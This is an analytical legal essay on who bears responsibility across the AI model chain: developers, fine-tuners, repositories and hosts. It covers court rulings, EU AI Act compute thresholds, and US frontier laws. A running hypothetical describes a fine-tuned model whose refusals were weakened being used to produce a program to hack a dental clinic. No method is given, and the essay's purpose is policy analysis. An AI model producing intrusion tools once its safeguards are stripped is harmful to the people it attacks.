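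Smith's reasoning is also less useful when a user deliberately asks for something harmful. Stability pointed out that Getty's own barrister had earlier accepted that the people who prompt the model for child abuse images, not Stability, commit the crime. Smith agreed, but said the watermarks were different because they can appear when nobody has asked for them. She was considering how an ordinary consumer would see the matter, which is a question in trade mark law and not a general theory of responsibility. The distinction would still matter to the dental clinic, which could not simply say that the output was A's doing, because the subscriber asked for a program to break into the clinic's computers and got one.

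Getty won very little. The law firm CMS describes the infringements as isolated and historic, involving some iStock watermarks and, from version 2.1, some Getty Images watermarks. Smith rejected the copyright claim because the finished model did not contain copies of the photographs.

### The Munich court and OpenAI

A week later, on 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI on similar grounds. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. It showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages against two OpenAI companies. The court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by attributing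 altered lyrics to them.

OpenAI had argued that the lyrics appeared only because users asked for them. The court disagreed, saying in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this." Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons in English. The court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, was responsible for the models' design and their memorisation of the lyrics, and operated the models. It added that the prompts were simple and that the models determined the specific content of the answers.

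The Munich case is in one respect a stronger precedent for holding developers responsible, because the court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that ChatGPT's users had asked for, unlike watermarks, which users don't want. The court's emphasis on simple prompts suggests that it might have been less strict if users had needed elaborate tricks to get the lyrics. The ruling offers less guidance to hosts that run other companies' models, because OpenAI had both trained the models and run the service, so the court did not need to decide which role mattered more.

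The two courts also differed on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. Smith accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of the photographs, and Getty did not dispute this. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that memorising them was itself a copyright infringement (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). If other courts agree with the Munich court, anyone who copies such a model's weights may also be copying the lyrics, so a fine-tuner or a repository could face a claim of its own even if it did not help choose the training data.

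Both judgments have gone to appeal. In December 2025, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had previously considered for an AI model (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings, but Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly (Fairhurst, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, 2026). Getty's appeal reached that court in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). It concerns how the copyright statute is interpreted, so it does not challenge Smith's findings about who released version 1. OpenAI's appeal was also still undecided at the end of July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno (*KI-Urteil*, 2026).

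The EU's Court of Justice may soon say more about who is responsible for a chatbot's answers. A Hungarian publisher has sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which answers questions using news articles it finds on the web. One issue is whether the chatbot's provider is the one using the articles. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, advised it to rule that this practice can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

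### Could a funder avoid responsibility for safety?

Suppose instead that a university group trained the model on computers lent by firm A and published the weights, while A promoted the model and sold access to a hosted version. B, C and D then acted as before, and the clinic lost its files. If a court approached safety as Smith approached direct liability for copyright, the group would be the releaser and A would not be responsible for the downloads. The clinic would have to sue the group, which probably has less money than A and fewer people to test models.

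The approach would also give companies a bad incentive. Stability was responsible for version 1.4 on DreamStudio, where it applied filters, but not for the download, which people could run without filters. Under a safety law with the same rule, a company would take on more responsibility by serving a model with safeguards than by helping a partner publish it without them.

The people involved knew that the two forms of access carried different risks. CompVis advised against using the weights in products without extra safety mechanisms. Two weeks before the release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, worried that someone would use the open model to make "horrible things" and that the public would blame Stability's filtered service, which had the same name. He suggested renaming the academic model. A different name might have protected Stability's reputation, but it would not have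 made the downloads safer.

English law does not necessarily allow this. A claimant might still be able to hold the funder jointly liable. The claimant could also argue in negligence that the funder was itself careless, for example because it supplied computing for a model that it knew its partner would publish and did not insist on any testing. Smith did not consider that question. The claimant would have to show that the funder owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when other people's decisions come between the funding and the harm.

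A control test could take account of the funder's power at an earlier stage. Before training began, Stability could presumably have let others use its computers only if they filtered the data, tested the finished model or agreed a release date. Mostaque also seems to have had some influence later. In July 2022 he told colleagues when the announcement would come and discouraged them from putting out more versions before the launch. Smith did not think the messages established that Stability controlled the release, but a safety rule could depend on whether a funder had enough influence to insist on precautions.

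Under such a rule, companies might stop lending computers to university researchers, who often cannot afford to train large models, because every loan would make the lender responsible for the result. The rule would also be hard to limit. Amazon supplied the computers that Stability lent to CompVis, and Mostaque had sent Amazon a link to the code in an email headed "Stable Diffusion launch preparation". Amazon therefore knew something about the project and could have withheld its computers, but it would be hard to justify calling it the releaser. A better test might be whether the funder helped plan the training or the release. Stability helped plan both, unlike a company that only rents out computers.

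Funders could try to get around this rule by staying out of the planning and signing contracts that give them no say over publication. To prevent that, the law would have to require anyone who knowingly pays for a frontier model to agree with their partner, before training starts, on who will test the model and who can stop the release.

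## When does a fine-tuner become the provider under EU law?

In the Getty case, Stability AI was not responsible for the release of a model it helped to make, because the claim depended on who performed one particular act. The EU's AI Act has a somewhat broader test. It puts most of the duties for a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently do many different tasks) on the model's "provider". A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it.

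Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, points out that the AI Act does not settle who must comply after someone other than the original provider fine-tunes a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer much of this question. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these rules and says it will follow its own reading. The guidelines cover only regulatory duties and leave compensation to other laws.

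### The provider of an unmodified model

The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning dangers that come from the most advanced models and could spread widely across the EU. The provider must also test such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

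The guidelines give examples of who the provider is, though the Commission warns that each case needs its own assessment.

| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A company trains a model and offers it in the EU | That company |
| A company has another firm develop a model, then puts it on the market itself | The company that commissioned it |
| A developer uploads its model to somebody else's repository | The developer |
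| A consortium has its members or others build a model and offers it | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A developer supplies a model outside the EU, and another firm builds it into a product for the EU | The developer, unless it clearly excluded the EU market, in which case the other firm |

A company can't avoid a provider's duties by paying a contractor to do the training. But it might avoid them if the contractor or a university partner publishes the model under its own name, as CompVis did with Stable Diffusion. To hold the funder responsible, the Commission would then have to treat the partners as a consortium and the funder as its coordinator.

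The rule on excluding the EU can impose duties on a firm that is badly placed to perform them. Suppose A's licence forbids any use of its model in the EU, but D builds the model into a service for European customers. D becomes the provider and has to summarise training data that it has probably never seen. This gives D a good reason to choose another model or bargain with A for the information. A, however, loses little revenue from the exclusion if it earns little in Europe, and people in Paris can download the weights as easily as before.

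### The open-source exemption

Some developers who publish their model's weights have fewer duties, provided the model does not pose systemic risk. They do not have to write the technical documentation or prepare information for firms that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative inside it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

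To qualify, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

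The developer must also not make money from access to the model. The Commission interprets this broadly. A developer counts as making money if it licenses the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if people can use the model only on the developer's own website and the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data usually counts too. Offering optional paid support does not, as long as the model is freely usable without it.

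A charges a licence fee, so it would not get the exemption from some paperwork even if its model were small. This is a mild benefit test, because profit can add to A's paperwork but doesn't make A the provider. The safety duties depend on systemic risk and apply whether or not the developer profits from the model.

### One third of the original training

Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of its own version only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

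Suppose A trained its model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and B used $10^{22}$ FLOP for the fine-tuning that weakened the refusals. The line is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 6 \times 10^{25} = 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

so B is 2,000 times below it. B could repeat the exercise with a thousand other datasets, one after another, and still use only half the computing needed to cross the line.

Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the guidelines provide a fallback for cases where B can't be expected to know A's figure and can't estimate it. B then becomes a provider at a third of the general threshold, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ if it does not. B would still be more than 300 times below the fallback threshold for A's model. But that threshold is a sixth of the one based on A's actual figure, so a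 fine-tuner can become a provider just because the original developer didn't disclose its training compute.

A fine-tuner that becomes the provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

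If B is not a provider, A may still be responsible for the effects of B's changes. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that A should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and developers know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, so it should presumably have considered fine-tuners like B.

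The rule applies only to modifications by somebody else. If A fine-tunes the model, or pays another firm to do so, the Commission treats the result as the same model and A as its provider. It can be harder to tell who made the modification when a customer fine-tunes a model through A's online service and never receives the weights. The guidelines give their clearest test of control in a footnote, which says that an important factor may be who controls the weights. In this case, that would point to A.

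### What does the amount of computing measure?

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training examples. Fine-tuning usually leaves $N$ unchanged, so

$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{N D_{\text{added}}}{N D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{added}}}{D_{\text{original}}}.$$

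The one-third threshold is therefore roughly a limit on how much data the fine-tuner adds, relative to the original training data. The Commission chose a relative figure because the same dataset takes ten times as much computing on a model ten times as large, so a fixed limit would make fine-tuners providers simply for working on large models.

But the amount of data is a poor measure of the danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of the methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, as happened to B.

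The relative line also has a strange effect for the largest models. Someone who trains a model from scratch with $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have made a model with systemic risk, but someone who uses $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to alter A's model is still below the line. Another gap appears just under the systemic-risk threshold. If a developer uses $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model and a fine-tuner adds $2 \times 10^{24}$, the total passes $10^{25}$, but the fine-tuner has used less than a third of the original amount. The Commission's consultation draft would have made the fine-tuner a provider in this situation. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, approved of that rule because it stopped companies from splitting the training between them to avoid the safety duties. The final version of the section on modifiers leaves the rule out.

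The amount of compute also doesn't measure control, because B has complete control over the weights of its version however little compute it used. Compute does track money and expertise. Anyone who can pay for $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP can also pay for safety tests and lawyers, so the threshold is a reasonable version of Teichmann's capability principle, though the Commission doesn't defend it that way.

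The best argument for the rule is that people can apply it. B can estimate how much computing it used from how many chips it rented and for how long, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30%. A rule based on risk would require B to test for dangers that it may never have heard of. Such a rule would also apply to a huge number of people, and imposing the full duties on most of them would be absurd. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

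B might still become the provider below the one-third threshold. The guidelines call that figure "indicative", and the underlying test considers whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk. The Commission could therefore decide that removing the refusals of a very capable model was significant, even if it took little computing. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing. A small firm that reads the FAQ will reasonably conclude that it does not need to do anything.

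B might also argue that it never placed its version on the market. Under the Act, that requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can be free of charge but might not cover two programmers giving away a hobby project. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning along the chain as possible loopholes.

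### Two proposals for small but dangerous changes

Williams and colleagues would mainly regulate the original developers, who would have to consider how others might modify their models. They would add duties for fine-tuners only if harm from modified models showed a need for them. Those duties might apply if the law already regulated the original model and the fine-tuner had either intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a much greater ability of the model in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computing. As an initial figure for heavy use, they mention 10% of the threshold for regulating original models, which would be $10^{24}$ FLOP if that threshold were $10^{25}$.

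A fine-tuner covered by these rules would register with the authority and show either that its version was not unacceptably risky or that it had dealt with the risk. The rules would work well against a company that deliberately removes refusals and advertises the result. They would not cover B, who did not know what the fine-tuning had done. A could change that with almost no effort by warning on its download page that any fine-tuning may weaken the refusals. The warning would have legal force under the proposal because it would give B a reason to suspect a problem.

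Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a simple risk assessment, which they call consequence scanning. A fine-tuner would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the assessment revealed a major risk. Their example is someone who fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because its maker would not be a provider and the original developer did not do the fine-tuning. They would also generally treat changing the weights to remove refusals as a substantial modification, even if it took very little compute.

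Hacker and Holweg's proposal covers more than the Commission's rule, including some dangerous changes that involve no training, but how well it works depends on the quality of the assessment. Someone who looked only at B's programming exercises would probably see no major risk. Hacker and Holweg warn, however, that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, so B would have had to test the finished model.

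Another drawback of both proposals is that they give a fine-tuner either no duties or quite serious ones. A smaller duty would suit B better. The law could require anyone who publishes a modified version of a model with systemic risk to run a standard set of harmful requests on the original and the modified version, and to publish the refusal rates. Williams and colleagues already suggest, as voluntary guidance, that original developers supply tests for modified models. The duty would not stop people who remove refusals on purpose, but repositories and hosts would know which versions came without test results.

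### Cursor's model built on Kimi

The Commission expected few modifications to cross its threshold at first, but at least one apparently has. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool (since renamed Grok Build), launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outside developer discovered this from an internal label. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, then said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

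If Kimi's training took $X$ FLOP, Cursor's took about $3X$, or nine times the threshold of $X/3$. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5, which followed in May, on the same base. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total computing for that version, which is about $5.7X$, or 17 times the threshold.

These are rounded figures for the public, not calculations by the Commission's method, which leaves out work such as failed experiments and safety testing. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also reports Robinson's quarter as a share of "pretraining", the large first stage of training, rather than of all the computing. Even so, Cursor's countable share for Composer 2 could be an eighth of what Robinson's figure suggests and still be above the line. Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes further pretraining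 and "high-compute" reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Composer 2 is therefore a documented case of a modification far beyond the line, rather than a borderline one.

Cursor would probably be the provider if it offers the model in the EU, as it presumably does. It might object that a programming model is not general-purpose. The Commission's consultation draft suggested that models capable only of coding were too narrow to qualify. Hacker and Holweg disagreed because software runs everything from hospitals to banks. The final guidelines count code as a kind of text and no longer list coding among their examples of narrow models.

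As a provider, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about Composer 2.5, lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Cursor might also have safety duties if the total compute used to train Composer 2 exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. That total is about four times the compute used for Kimi's original training, so it exceeds $10^{25}$ if the original training took more than $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

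The rule seems sensible here because Cursor changed the model a great deal, knows far more than Moonshot about the result, and has the money to test it. But the rule depends on people knowing where a model came from, and Cursor did not tell them until somebody found the label.

### High-risk systems and the changes of 2026

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use, and for the models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system to a high-risk one. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's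 purpose.

None of this depends on how much computing is used. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few job applications through ChatGPT. The department immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no weights and a person checks every result. B, however, can remove the refusals from one of the world's most capable models and probably have no duties at all. The difference makes some sense, because the employer controls the use that could harm the applicants, while B doesn't know what its users will do. But it means that a small change of purpose makes someone a provider under the Act much more readily than a small change of weights does.

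Hacker and Holweg would also apply the naming rule to general-purpose models. If a firm called PromptCompany named someone else's model "PromptCompany-GPT", it would become the model's provider, because it would be using its own reputation to win trust. They would let the firm avoid this by choosing an invented name like "UnicornGPT", so the rule might affect how firms name their models more than how they test them.

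The employer also has more time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for listed uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the same dates. The law did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

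On 2 August 2026 the Commission also gained the power to enforce those duties. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both base developers, about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission could fine B as a provider only if it disregarded its own one-third figure.

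## Who counts as the developer in American frontier AI laws?

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. All three put their duties on a "frontier developer", which is roughly whoever carried out or started a training run of more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Firm A trained its model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so it would have heavy duties in Europe and none under these laws. Suppose instead that A used $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, spent more than $100 million on computing, and has annual revenue of $1 billion, so that these laws apply to it.

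### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt dealt much more with what happens downstream. The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have applied to "covered models", which were trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a cost above $100 million.

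The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. Before training, the developer had to write a safety plan explaining how its tests accounted for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A would therefore have had to consider fine-tuners like B before publishing.

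The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled, so A would not have had to recall copies that others had downloaded after publication.

Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner became a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer stayed responsible if the fine-tuning fell below either figure. For the smallest covered models, the compute threshold was close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original training compute. But it did not rise with the size of the model, so for a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP it would have been 3% of the original compute.

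The definition of a derivative was poorly drafted for cheap fine-tuning, which is the usual kind. It covered copies fine-tuned with *no more* than $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at a cost of *more* than $10 million. If $100 million buys $10^{26}$ FLOP, B's $10^{22}$ FLOP cost about $10,000, so B's version was not a derivative under the literal wording. The legislature presumably meant to include such versions. A might have been responsible anyway, because its safety plan had to cover modifications and its release of the original could have "materially enabled" the harm.

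SB 1047 also put duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be able to shut the computers down. Stable Diffusion was far too small for this rule, but a company in Amazon's position could have had these duties if the model had been large enough. The bill voided contracts that made customers take on a developer's liability under the bill in return for access, so A could not have used its licence to pass that liability to D.

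### The three laws that passed

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A California State Assembly analysis calls it much narrower than SB 1047 and describes its approach as "very light-touch". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 1047 would have required developers to act against downstream misuse, whereas SB 53 relies on policies and reports and does not make developers liable for what others do.

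New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Large developers must register in Illinois from January 2027, and they must publish safety plans and have annual audits from January 2028.

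American frontier AI laws define the developer in nearly identical terms. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year count as "large" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

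Revenue therefore determines how many duties a developer has, not who counts as the developer. This is a weak benefit test, or perhaps a capability test, since a company with high revenue can afford more precautions. But a start-up that has raised billions and sold little can train the world's most capable model and have only the lighter duties. New York's original law avoided this by counting a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue figure. Spending on training seems a better guide to how much risk a company creates, though revenue is easier to check.

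The words "initiated the training" should cover a company that hires a contractor to train its model, and might also cover a funder if the project began at its request. New York and Illinois go a little further by defining a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". A company and a university laboratory that planned a training run together, as Stability AI and CompVis did, might therefore count as one developer. But the New York State Assembly (2026) text exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. If an exempt university started the project and trained the model on a company's computers, the company could argue that nobody had any duties.

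### Fine-tuning, distillation and sale

All three laws count later fine-tuning toward the compute total. If A trained a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and then used $2 \times 10^{25}$ to fine-tune it, A would cross the threshold. The laws are less clear about what happens when a different company does the fine-tuning. They count modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", without specifying whose model that was.

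California and New York also require that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold. The natural reading is that a fine-tuner's own computing must exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks this wording, so an Illinois court could more easily add the original developer's computing to the fine-tuner's.

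For Cursor, which added about three times the $X$ FLOP of Kimi's original training, the two readings differ only slightly. Cursor alone passes $10^{26}$ if $X$ is more than $3.3 \times 10^{25}$, and the combined total passes it if $X$ is more than $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. The difference is much larger for B. If the compute is combined, any training B adds to A's $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is over the threshold, so two programmers would become frontier developers by fine-tuning for an afternoon. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this. But the natural reading also has a gap. If one company trains a model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and another adds $3 \times 10^{25}$, neither is a frontier developer, even though the model's training used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in total.

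Distillation leaves a larger gap, because it can give a small model similar abilities to a large one with much less computing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature first passed, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause, and neither do the other two laws. A distilled model is a new model rather than a modification of the large one, so the computing used to train the large model probably doesn't count toward the distilled model's total. A could then publish a distilled version without the report it would owe for the original.

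New York's first version also let a developer pass its duties to a buyer by transferring all its intellectual property rights in a model. Under the current laws, a sale only requires a large developer to update its registration in New York or Illinois. The seller is still the model's frontier developer because the definition depends on who trained the model. A buyer that has never trained such a model is not a frontier developer, so it could decide on its own to publish the weights without filing anything. If it bought the whole company instead, the company would keep its duties, and the buyer's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold.

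The same amendment removed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For harm done by another person, the ban combined tests of causation and control. It applied only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

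### Duties in the clinic's chain

The table shows who would have duties if A trained and published its larger model, B fine-tuned it with $10^{22}$ FLOP, C stored the files and D ran B's version for subscribers in all three states.

| Firm | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base developer and releaser | Safety plan covering later modifications, safeguards, annual audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | As in New York, plus annual audit |
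| B, fine-tuner | None | None | None | None |
| C, repository | None | None | None | None |
| D, inference host | None, unless it also rented out a very large cluster for training | None | Probably none | Probably none |

D "deploys" the model under these laws, since the word covers making a model available to others for use or copying. C arguably does too. But the duties that come with deployment apply only to frontier developers.

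A clumsy penalty clause leaves some doubt about D's position in New York and Illinois. The Illinois clause sets a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. New York's clause is almost the same, and neither law defines a large frontier model. An official could argue that D must not run A's model unless A has registered. The better reading is that only companies required to register can be fined for failing to, because the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section" and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

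A's duties would do little to help the clinic. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and the clinic's attacker ran the program himself. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits for breach of these laws, although the clinic could still sue under ordinary law. New York's law also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

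For catastrophic harm, there is a good case for concentrating on A, because it knows the most about the model, it can afford proper tests, and regulators have only a few such companies to watch. Its safety plan must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, while a publisher still has control of the model. But unlike SB 1047, the current laws do not expressly require A to test what happens after fine-tuning. A careful company would do so anyway, because "deploy" includes making a model available for modification, but a less careful one could write a plan that considers only the original model.

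California may revise its definitions. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The state's technology department must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it applies.

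### Federal proposals

Congress could override much of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the "development" of AI models, meaning what a developer does or directs before deployment, and could displace all three frontier laws. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and apply their general laws.

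Under this division, the states would lose most of their power over A but keep their power over D, because nearly everything A can do about safety comes before it publishes the weights. The draft would replace the state rules with federal duties for frontier developers, but those would also expire after three years.

In July the pair introduced a bill based on one part of the draft (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the $10^{26}$ threshold and the definition based on training. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million *and* spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover many well-funded start-ups that the state laws treat as small, but not those with almost no sales. At least every six months, a licensed outside organisation would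 also have to assess whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate.

The bill's most useful change is to list releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If A had first sold access to its model and published the weights a year later, it would have to publish a new report by the day the weights came out, with the results of any risk assessment under its safety plan. The state laws also require new reports for substantially modified models, but they don't define the term, so A could argue that the model itself hadn't changed. The bill still places no duty on a separate party that releases a model it did not train.

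Senators are working on a bill closer to SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether "developer" would include fine-tuners or companies that publish other people's models. None of these federal proposals is law, and any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027. Other federal bills deal with compensation rather than precautions.

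### A definition based on decisions

Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, defines the developer differently in the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model statute he drafted for Congress. Under it, a developer both determines the objectives of training or fine-tuning and "performs or directs" the training, fine-tuning or release. Directing a release includes deciding whether, when and how to make the weights available. Anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the new version, however little computing it took. Anyone who operates an AI system for others to use, or offers one to them, is a "deployer".

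This is much closer to a control test than the state definitions are. A is the developer of the original model, B is the developer of the version that stopped refusing requests, and D is a deployer. C fits neither definition if it only stores files. But the labels alone create few duties. Ball would require safety plans only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, so B would count as a developer but would not need a safety plan.

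The labels might matter more in lawsuits. Ball proposes that courts consider how a model was distributed and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the setting where the harm occurred. D, but not A, had material control over D's service. This favours A because the test measures control at the time of the harm, although Ball adds that neither factor creates a presumption for or against liability.

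Ball's definition would still miss some companies that release models because of the word "and". A company would not be a developer if it directed a model's release but left its partner to choose the training objectives, or if it bought a finished model and published it. Changing "and" to "or" would cover both, but it might also cover anyone who uploaded another copy of weights that were already public. A narrower amendment could make whoever decides on the first publication of a frontier model responsible for testing it beforehand, whether or not they trained it.

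## When does a later change or misuse cut off the original developer's liability?

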